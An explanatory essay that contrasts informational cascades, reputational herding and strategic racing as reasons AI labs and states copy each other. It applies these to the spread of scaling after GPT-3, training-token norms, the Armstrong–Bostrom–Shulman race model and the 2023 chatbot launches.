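# Imitation among AI labs and states: herding compared with strategic racing

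## Three reasons to copy a rival, and how to tell them apart

AI labs, the companies that develop advanced AI, often make similar decisions within months of one another, and so do the governments that fund and regulate them. Such imitation is much older than AI. Economists have studied it among farmers, doctors and fund managers, and management scholars have studied it among rival firms. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) note that massive investment in new technologies has repeatedly ended in a severe downturn, and they explain these episodes with a model of herding.

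In a simplified case, five labs are each deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on training a much larger model, and none knows whether it will be worth the money. One lab goes ahead in January. By December the other four have done the same.

The four followers may have reasoned that the first lab would not have spent so much without good evidence. Their executives may have worried about being the only ones to wrongly stay out. Or the labs may have expected a rival with a better model to take their customers, which made a larger model worth more even though their opinion of the technology had not changed.

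Herding means that actors converge on one choice because they see others making it, either to gain information or to protect their reputations. Strategic racing is competition in which a rival's action changes the payoff of one's own, even if it reveals nothing about the technology. The difference matters for policy because showing labs each other's test results should usually help if they copy for lack of information, but may do nothing if they are racing. In a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, such openness can make the race more dangerous.

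### Copying because a rival may know something

The standard model of copying for information comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). Applied to AI labs, the model assumes that they choose in turn whether to adopt an expensive technique, which at the start is as likely to be worth adopting as not. Each lab has a private signal, which is evidence only it can see, such as the results of its own small experiments. The signal is right with probability p, where p is above one half. Each lab sees earlier labs' choices but not their signals. A lab whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

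Let p be 0.7, and suppose the technique is worth adopting. Lab A has only its own signal, so it follows that signal, and everyone can infer the signal from A's choice. Say A adopts. If lab B also has a good signal, it adopts too. If B has a bad signal, the two signals cancel and B tosses a coin.

Lab C now sees two adoptions. It knows that A had a good signal and that B probably did, so the chance that the technique is worth adopting is about 75%. If C's own signal is bad, the chance falls to 57%, which is still better than even, so C adopts anyway. Because C would have adopted with either signal, lab D learns nothing from C's choice. D is therefore in the same position C was in, and so is every lab after it. This is an informational cascade, a sequence in which actors rationally follow earlier choices regardless of their own signals, so their choices reveal nothing new.

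Two rejections start a cascade of rejection in the same way. If A and B choose differently, C infers that their signals conflicted, and the process starts again with C in A's place.

With these numbers, A and B both adopt 59.5% of the time (49% from two good signals, and 10.5% from a good signal followed by a bad one and a lucky coin). They both reject 19.5% of the time, and they split in the remaining 21%. A split only restarts the process, so the share of cascades that go wrong is 19.5 out of 79, or about 25%. The general formula is:

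P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

The same figure holds when the technique is a bad one, except that the wrong cascade is then one in which everybody buys it.

A lab that ignored its rivals would be wrong 30% of the time, and watching them lowers that only to 25%. If the labs pooled their signals and followed the majority, they would be wrong about 16% of the time with five labs and less than 2% with 25. But once a cascade begins, each lab copies the others whatever its own signal, so its choice no longer reveals that signal. After four labs have chosen, a cascade has begun in about 96% of cases.

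The outcome therefore depends heavily on who happens to move first. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues note in their 2021 survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that the signals good, good, bad, bad lead everyone to adopt, while the same signals in reverse lead everyone to reject. An acknowledged leader makes mistakes more likely. If A's evidence is known to be even slightly better than everyone else's, B defers to A at once, and the whole industry acts on a single signal, which puts its error rate back near 30%.

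Abhijit Banerjee published a similar result in 1992 with a different set-up. His decision-makers each pick a point on a line and gain something only if it is exactly right. Some have no signal, and the rest have one that either gives the right point or is pure noise, but they cannot tell which. People copy an earlier choice exactly because it has a real chance of being right, while a point just beside it has almost none.

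This result depends on the all-or-nothing payoff. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades typically do not form when people can adjust their choices by small amounts and near misses still earn some reward, because each choice then reveals a little of the chooser's evidence. The 1992 models therefore should not be applied too literally to AI. Labs choose how much to spend as well as whether to spend, so a doubtful lab can spend less, and rivals can infer its doubt from the smaller amount. Cascades are more plausible when the choice is all-or-nothing, such as whether to open a new line of research.

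Cascades are also fragile. Suppose A and B have adopted, and somebody then publishes a negative result as reliable as one lab's private signal. The next lab's estimate drops from 75% to 57%. The lab now follows its own signal again, adopting if a good signal raises the estimate to 75% and staying out if a bad one lowers it to 36%. The numbers would be the same if fifty more labs had adopted in the meantime, because those adoptions carried no information.

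Bikhchandani and colleagues show that releasing a weak public signal before anyone has chosen can leave some decision-makers worse off, because it makes the first choices less informative to those who come later. Once a cascade has begun, releasing public evidence benefits everyone.

The basic model also assumes that nobody sees how earlier bets turned out. AI labs often can, by testing a rival's model once it is on sale. Each release is then a public signal, so a pure cascade among labs should be short-lived unless the results take years to arrive or are hard to interpret.

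### Copying to avoid failing alone

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, offered a different explanation. Managers in their model care about what the labour market thinks of their ability, and under some conditions they ignore their own substantive evidence and copy other managers. Reputational herding is copying by people whose boards, investors or voters judge them against their peers, so that failing alone damages their reputation more than failing with others.

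*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) describes the model. Two managers consider the same investment, one after the other. Each is either able or inept, and neither the managers nor their employers know which. An able manager receives an informative signal about the investment, while an inept one receives only noise. The model also assumes that able managers all receive the same signal because they read the same evidence. When that evidence is misleading, they are all misled together, whereas inept managers make their mistakes at random.

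An illustrative example shows why shared failure then draws less blame. Suppose that half of all managers are able, that able managers all receive the same signal, which is right 70% of the time, and that an inept manager's signal is a coin toss. Success and failure are equally likely beforehand, and employers take each manager's choice as an honest report of her signal. If the second manager is wrong while the first is right, employers lower the chance that she is able from 50% to 20%, because two able managers would have agreed. If both are wrong, the chance is 53%, slightly above the original 50%. If she is right while the first is wrong, it is 47%, slightly below the original.

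Suppose a second manager's signal contradicts the first manager's choice. The two signals cancel, so the investment looks like an even bet. Employers will on average put her chance of being able at 33% if she dissents and 58% if she goes along, so she goes along. Employers who understand this will learn nothing from her agreement and will stay at 50%, which is still better for her than dissenting.

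If able managers made their mistakes independently, being wrong would hurt her reputation equally whether she was alone or in company (the chance would be 37.5% either way), and in this example she would have no reason to copy. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that herding requires correlated errors. *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) shows that this holds only in a special case of the model, such as the even odds above. If success looked likelier than failure from the start, the second manager may copy an investment even when signals are independent, because she wants to be on the side that will probably prove right, and correlation strengthens this tendency.

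*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* (Yan, 2025) derives two further predictions. Decision-makers with a high reputation should herd less, because they trust their own signals more and can survive a bad outcome. Herding should also increase when experts' information is highly correlated. In a cascade, correlated information should instead reduce herding, because a rival who has seen the same evidence adds little new information. Yan compared stock analysts who had won an award with runners-up of similar ability and found results broadly consistent with the reputational account. The heads of AI labs may not behave like stock analysts, but investors and journalists certainly compare lab heads with one another.

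### Copying to keep up

Strategic racing can happen without any uncertainty about the technology. Even if every lab already knows exactly how good the larger model will be, the first lab's decision changes the position of the other four. Customers and skilled staff can now go to a lab that has one, so the others stand to lose more by doing nothing than they did in December. Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, call this rivalry-based imitation: firms copy to maintain competitive parity or to limit rivalry among themselves. A government may likewise start a military AI programme because a neighbour has one, even if it has learned nothing new about whether such programmes work.

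### Telling the motives apart

Lieberman and Asaba contrast rivalry-based imitation with information-based imitation, in which firms follow others they believe are better informed. One way to separate the two is to look at whom firms copy. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Asaba and Lieberman, 1999), tried this on the Japanese soft-drink industry, where imitation was intense. An edible-oil company with a small drinks business launched a honey drink in 1985, Suntory followed in 1986, and in 1989 alone 28 firms introduced one.

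If firms copy for information, they should follow larger companies, whose choices look better informed. If they copy out of rivalry, they should match companies like themselves. Asaba and Lieberman found that drink makers followed larger competitors into brand-new categories but often matched rivals with similar resources in established ones. If AI is at all similar, herding should matter most when a line of research or a type of product is new, and racing should matter more once there is a market to lose. The evidence for herding is ambiguous, though, because a large firm's entry may also stimulate demand for a new drink, which gives smaller firms a reason to follow regardless of what the large firm knew.

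The models suggest four more direct tests.

| Question | Copying for information | Copying for reputation | Strategic racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does copying stop when public evidence turns? | Yes, sometimes after very little evidence | Perhaps not until peers start to leave | Not while the rival's move still threatens a loss |
| Do actors override their own evidence? | Yes, because they think earlier choices are better evidence | Yes, even if they still think the others are wrong | They need not |
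| Do boards, investors or voters judge them against peers? | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Would they copy if the rival's choice taught them nothing? | No | Yes, if dissent would still look bad | Yes |

The test of public evidence relies on a contrast from Bikhchandani and colleagues. Conformity based on payoffs or sanctions on deviants grows more robust as more people join, whereas a cascade of a thousand people can be as fragile as a cascade of three. The test works best with small pieces of bad news, because overwhelming evidence that a technique is worthless would also stop a race, where nobody needs to match a rival's useless product.

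Finding out whether a lab overrode its own evidence is harder because it requires internal records or candid testimony. Public statements are weak evidence, since a lab that copied for any of these reasons has reason to say it believed in the technology all along.

Real events sometimes come close to showing whether a lab would copy a rival's choice that revealed nothing new. The rival may be acting on a government order, or may already have published everything it knows. If other labs still follow, they are not doing it for information. They could be racing or protecting their reputations, and to tell which, one has to ask who judges the labs' leaders and with whom those leaders are compared.

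All of this assumes that the labs influenced each other, which they may not have. Bikhchandani and Sharma count an investor as herding only if knowing what others decided changes her own decision. They call herding "spurious" when people act alike because they face similar problems with similar information. Devenow and Welch (1996) make the same point about investors who all buy "hot" stocks, perhaps because they all received the same news. A fall in the price of computing power, or a striking published result such as OpenAI's 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3, could lead five labs to make the same bet even if none of them looked at the others. Announcement dates don't show whether one lab copied another, since a lab that announces in June may have decided before its rival announced in January.

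Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that data on trades and prices alone can separate the causes of herding, because these data do not show what investors expected. Separating the causes is somewhat easier for AI labs, because there are few of them and their leaders talk a lot, but the same difficulty remains.

Bikhchandani and colleagues say in their survey that most real applications involve several of these motives at once. For example, a race can make labs determined to match whatever the leader does, while the leader itself may have chosen its technique in a cascade that two early adopters started.

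## How the bet on scaling spread after GPT-3

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that larger neural networks, trained with more data and computation, keep gaining general ability. At the start of 2020, few researchers outside OpenAI firmly believed it. By September 2022, ten other groups, including Google's sister lab DeepMind and the Korean internet company Naver, had trained language models roughly on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3.

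### What GPT-3 showed, and who believed it

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training), ten times as many as any earlier dense language model. The OpenAI team gave it each task in writing, sometimes with a few dozen examples, and did no further training. On TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several. The second score was a record among models that answered from memory, including those trained specially for the quiz. The team also trained seven smaller versions, and on most tasks scores rose fairly smoothly with size. GPT-3 still struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and inference.

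The smooth rise mattered more than any single score because it suggested that an even larger model would do better. Few people drew that conclusion at first. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that the paper received almost no attention, and that the public took notice only when OpenAI let people try the model.

Gwern thought that OpenAI's rivals had the hardware, money and people to scale up their own models, but didn't believe in scaling enough to try. He considered Google Brain, Google's in-house lab, too practical and short-term for such an expensive gamble. DeepMind expected general intelligence to require the right algorithms, which it would have to invent one by one, using a lot of computation on each once it worked. OpenAI had less funding and fewer staff than DeepMind and would have lost if it had taken the same approach, so it had little to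 lose by betting on scaling. This is roughly the reverse of reputational herding, because failing alone would have hurt OpenAI little more than failing alongside others.

Gwern, an outsider relying largely on what the labs published and what researchers posted on Twitter, noted on 26 October 2020 that no rival model had come near GPT-3, and doubted that it would start an arms race. DeepMind began training a larger model the following month and announced it a year later. In a later comment, Gwern complained that rivals had imitated GPT-3 without exceeding it by much, because nobody at the relevant companies truly believed in scaling. The complaint had some merit, since the largest dense model of 2021 was only three times the size of GPT-3, while GPT-3 had been 117 times the size of its predecessor. But by 2025 Gwern had added the note "Roughly, yes" to the essay's question about an arms race.

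### How fast rivals followed

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier studied how quickly other developers followed OpenAI, and why. His case studies covered nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like", meaning similar in design and purpose and at least about as capable. The other two were clearly weaker, but he found them interesting for other reasons.

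DeepMind was the quickest to catch up. It finished Gopher, a better model than GPT-3 with 280 billion parameters, seven months after the GPT-3 paper appeared. The first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came in May 2022, about two years after the paper. By then the estimated cost of the final training run had fallen from $12 million to $1.7 million, partly because of better chips.

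For most developers the main obstacle was computing power, followed by expertise. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, but were held back by not grasping how useful such models were or how predictably scale improved them. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that sped developers up most, ahead of donated computing power and open-source software.

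Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 brought forward the scaling work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell whether inside knowledge, the paper itself or the later excitement caused this.

Geoffrey Irving, listed last on the Gopher paper, gave him a reason to lean towards the lower end. Irving said that DeepMind had already begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, "but GPT-3 did add an organizational push". On this account, some people at DeepMind already favoured scaling, and a rival's success helped them get their way. Their managers may have learned something about the technology or disliked seeing OpenAI ahead, and Irving's remark is consistent with either explanation.

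### Whether the followers were in a cascade

The labs that followed GPT-3 had much more to go on than one another's choices, which are all that labs in a cascade have. OpenAI published its results, including the failures, and then let outsiders use the model. A lab that read the paper and decided to scale up was learning from evidence, much as it would from a good experiment of its own. The timing also supports this explanation, because excitement surged when people began posting examples of what GPT-3 could do, months before any other developer announced a comparable model.

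Labs also had almost no one to copy except OpenAI. DeepMind did not disclose Gopher until December 2021, when *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) described it. By then Naver, the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs, and Microsoft with Nvidia had all announced their own large models, so DeepMind's choice cannot have influenced them unless word had leaked. Many of GPT-3's followers saw one lab bet on scaling and could see the results, rather than a series of labs making the bet with unknown results.

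Some developers may also have wanted to announce a bigger model than OpenAI's. AI21's Jurassic-1 had 178 billion parameters, just 3 billion more than GPT-3. PanGu-alpha, which the Chinese company Huawei built with several partners, had 207 billion, although its training used only about a sixth as much computation as GPT-3's and Cottier was 90% confident that it was the weaker model. A developer who simply wanted the best model for the money had no obvious reason to aim just past 175 billion, so these sizes look more like a result of rivalry or concern for reputation than of learning.

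### The 300-billion-token habit

The closest fit to a cascade is a narrower decision, about how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more text. The computation needed for training is roughly

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments on which the model trains. With a fixed budget, doubling the model therefore means halving the text.

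Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the best amount of text only as C^0.27. By that estimate, a lab with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times bigger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers built much bigger models and barely changed the amount of text. The model sizes and token counts below come from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

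| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
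| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The developers followed Kaplan's rule only loosely. If GPT-3 is the starting point, the rule gives about 360 billion tokens for Gopher and 450 billion for Megatron-Turing. Gopher was trained on 300 billion, the same as GPT-3, and Megatron-Turing on fewer. DeepMind had plenty of text left, since Rae and colleagues used less than 13% of the tokens they had collected. Hoffmann and colleagues write that developers were following GPT-3's training set-up as well as Kaplan's paper, and GPT-3's figure of 300 billion tokens seems to have become the industry norm.

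Hoffmann's team, also at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the computation calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. They then trained Chinchilla with the same computation as Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing, which was over seven times larger, on most of the tests used for both. Cottier estimates that the new rule let a developer match GPT-3 with about a third of the computation.

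It took two more years for researchers to work out where the old rule had gone wrong. Hoffmann's team suspected the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training. They thought that Kaplan's team should have adjusted its gradual decline to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by starting from Kaplan's set-up and correcting one thing at a time. Kaplan's raw exponent for model size, before an adjustment that lowered it to 0.73, was 0.88, and they got about 0.85. It fell in steps:

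- Counting the computation in the model's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered it to 0.70.
- Shortening the warm-up at the start of training, which was too long for small models, lowered it to 0.60.
- Fixing the decline of the learning rate, Hoffmann's suspect, only took it to 0.57.
- Tuning the training settings to each model's size brought it to about 0.5, Hoffmann's figure, even without that fix.

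In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the error to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team excluded those that represent the vocabulary and word positions, which hardly matter in a large model but make up much of a small one, and Kaplan's models were small. Pearce and Song trained five models, none with more than 5 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the same ones as Kaplan. The mistake was therefore cheap to find, at least for somebody who knew where to look, but developers spent millions over two years on training runs based on it.

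This resembles a cascade in that the later developers' choices added almost no evidence. An observer in 2021 who saw five large models trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter should not have counted them as five independent confirmations of the recipe. But these developers also had a published study to rely on, and people who trust the same flawed study will make the same mistake without watching each other. A cascade also requires some developers to have had contrary evidence and set it aside, and there is no sign that any did. It seems more likely that nobody checked, perhaps because copying a respectable recipe was easier.

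The habit did break quickly. Hoffmann's Chinchilla paper came out in March 2022, and by May Gwern was predicting in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that dense models would not grow beyond the 540 billion parameters of Google's new PaLM. Pearce and Song credit Chinchilla with starting a trend towards smaller models trained on more data. This speed fits a cascade, but the evidence from Chinchilla was too strong to make this a good test. A clear improvement for the same compute would also have persuaded a lab that was racing, and a lab that cared about its reputation would have gained little from a huge parameter count once everyone knew that a smaller model could be better.

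Hoffmann's rule has not become a new habit among developers. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of the field, describes models that developers deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a correction to Hoffmann's formula that restores part of Kaplan's.

### Whether the herd was right

In 2020 Gwern named Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as a believer in scaling. In November 2025 Sutskever said that scaling had led everyone to do the same thing. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, spoke of a "herd effect".

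The results of 2026 are evidence against the complaint that the labs settled on a poor technique. AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics that year, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, came in November after more than 160 years of attempts. But developers now add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeded, so these systems are not just larger versions of GPT-3. The results support scale combined with other methods, and they do not show how far the 2020 approach would have gone alone.

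Herding loses information even when the herd is right, because a correct cascade hides the labs' private signals as much as a wrong one does. When every lab pursues one approach, they all learn a lot about it but very little about what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. Even if that approach led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the proof would not show whether a neglected method would have got there sooner.

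DeepMind's Gato, a single model trained on many kinds of task, may be an example of such a loss. In a note added later to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern writes that work on Gato ended after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, when Google merged its two AI labs and told DeepMind to concentrate on a competing language model. If so, the cause was closer to racing than to herding, because ChatGPT's popularity made a competing product more urgent but gave Google no evidence about whether Gato would work.

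### Spending as a contest

Labs can also all invest huge sums without misjudging the technology or copying anyone's beliefs. *The AI investment race*, a July 2026 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, models the AI boom as a contest between firms for a few dominant positions.

A much simpler contest shows why this leads to overspending. Suppose that five labs compete for a market worth 100 billion dollars, and that each lab's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. In equilibrium, each lab spends 16 billion dollars, for a total of 80 billion. If each spent 1 billion instead, the market would be worth just as much and each lab would still have a one-in-five chance of winning it. But no lab can safely cut back alone, because its chance of winning would shrink.

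In the BIS model, spending also produces something useful, so part of the investment is worthwhile. Based on figures from company accounts and disclosed deals, the model estimates investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times when demand responds less to price. Debt makes a bust more damaging, because AI hardware has few other uses and firms in trouble must sell it cheaply. The rush to commit money early makes a bust more likely.

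These figures estimate how much firms overspend if they are in such a contest, but they don't test whether the contest explains the spending better than herding does. A crash would not distinguish the two explanations either, because Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel's herding model also produces booms that end in busts. Firms' private forecasts would be more informative. If firms were herding because they took rivals' investments as evidence of the technology's value, their forecasts should have risen when rivals invested, and better public evidence about the technology could have restrained their spending. In a contest, they could have forecast the technology's value correctly and overspent anyway.

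## Race models and the chatbot launches of 2023

Labs in a race may cut back on safety as well as waste money. Safety testing takes time, so a lab that fears coming second has a reason to do less of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in a journal in 2016, models this incentive.

### How the model works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

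A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The term e is enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival succeeds first. It ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger μ is, the more capability matters. Safety can change a score by at most 1, so when μ is large, a weak team usually can't catch a strong one by skimping on safety.

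Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then choose the same s. If one team lowers its s by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so it gains εse/μ.
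- It already had a 1/n chance of winning, and a win is now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if μ is at least en. Adding teams makes each one less careful, because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by making its own victory riskier.

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', the equilibrium is s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams take more precautions because they are likely to win anyway.

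If all the competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its advantage over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would be slightly less than s − Δ if it won that way and s(1 − e) if it lost, where e is the level of enmity, so it has no reason to try if s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

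Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these risks of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Three teams, e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 50% | 62.5% | 63% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In the first race, the risk doubles when teams learn their own capability, and learning their rivals' capability adds only two points. Openness between rivals does far more harm when μ is 4. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner takes risks only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are strong. But with enmity at 0.5, openness between rivals makes the race slightly safer.

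Labs in a cascade would make better decisions if they revealed their private signals, because those signals are evidence about whether a technology is worth having. In this race model, revealing capabilities usually makes a disaster more likely. It shows teams who is likely to get the technology first, and they don't learn from their rivals whether AI works.

Real disclosures often contain both kinds of information. When a lab publishes its model's test scores, its rivals learn that the method works and also how far behind they are.

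### When openness makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their version, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and a state's chance of winning is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is its score minus its rival's, and m is how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.25 ahead wins 56% of the time if m is 1, 82% if m is 6, and over 99% if m is 20.

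When states publish their capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are decisive. In the case they plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the ranking switches at m = 6. They still find that states unaware of even their own capability are at least as safe as states that know only their own.

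Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, to illustrate the value of knowing about a rival. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the government to delay while scientists did more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that ignition was improbable, but some worry remained until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the government pressed ahead partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

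The missile race of the 1950s is a similar case. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have slowed this race. But the launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 openly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later.

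These cases fit the model but do not test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and Americans also learned something about Soviet rockets from Sputnik that would have mattered even without a space race.

### An experiment with a simple race

Experiments can rule out learning about the technology by telling everyone the rules. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online to play companies developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it.

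The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, while a single round paid at most 2.4. Unsafe choices increased the chance that a winner would lose everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The main analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 people. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found practically no difference. They had also expected a person's general willingness to take risks to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

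The other results come from unplanned analyses. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players had little reason to copy their opponents to gain information, since they knew the rules, and no board or investor was comparing them with their peers. They may have been trying to keep up or retaliating.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). When the analysis left out players' first-round choices, the effect was smaller and no longer significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, with those ahead more likely to choose it again. The experiment supports the idea that one competitor's risk-taking encourages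 another's, but provides much less evidence on whether those who fall behind are the most reckless.

### Microsoft's worry about Google

Microsoft was afraid of falling behind in AI long before ChatGPT. In the email exchange *Thoughts on OpenAI*, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, discussed why Microsoft should invest in the lab (Nadella and Scott, 2019). The emails later emerged in the US antitrust case against Google.

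Scott admitted he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed to get AI to play games. He took them more seriously once they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce Google's language model BERT, even with the design to work from. Google had meanwhile put such models into its products, and one measure of how well its search engine answered questions had jumped by 10 percentage points. Scott wrote that he "got very, very worried". Nadella forwarded Scott's email to the chief financial officer, saying it explained why he wanted to go ahead.

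The email shows both learning and racing. Scott changed his mind about the technology because he saw rivals' results. But a company that did not compete with Google could have learned the same thing from BERT without being very worried.

GeekWire reported in 2026, from records in another lawsuit, that Microsoft had been reluctant to expand its support for OpenAI in early 2018, although Scott feared that the lab might leave for Amazon and criticise Microsoft on the way out. Rivalry with Amazon and concern for its reputation were evidently not enough to persuade Microsoft. It invested a billion dollars in July 2019, after Google's results had changed Scott's mind and OpenAI had offered Microsoft exclusive rights to provide its cloud computing. Nadella later testified that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on language models more promising than the alternatives. Gates disagreed and wanted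 Microsoft to build its own.

### The launches

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. In December, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". By January 2023, Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year, according to a later Times report that Slashdot quoted.

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT. Grant and Metz gave two reasons for Google's caution. False or offensive answers could damage its brand, and a chatbot that answered questions directly would give people less reason to click on advertisements, which brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue.

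Google announced its chatbot Bard on Monday 6 February 2023. On Tuesday, Microsoft presented a version of its search engine Bing with ChatGPT's functions built in. On Wednesday, Reuters pointed out that Bard had made a mistake in Google's advertisement (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*). Bard had said that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had taken it in 2004. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value that day, while Microsoft's shares rose by about 3%.

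Microsoft's demonstration of Bing also contained errors. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, reported that Bing had listed the clothing company Gap's adjusted operating margin as 5.9% when the real figure was 3.9%. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, found this and several other mistakes.

Google opened Bard to the public in March, the same month that Baidu, China's leading search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot. Before Bard's launch, one Google employee called it "a pathological liar", and another warned that its scuba-diving advice could lead to serious injury or death, according to Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The article is a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation that drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

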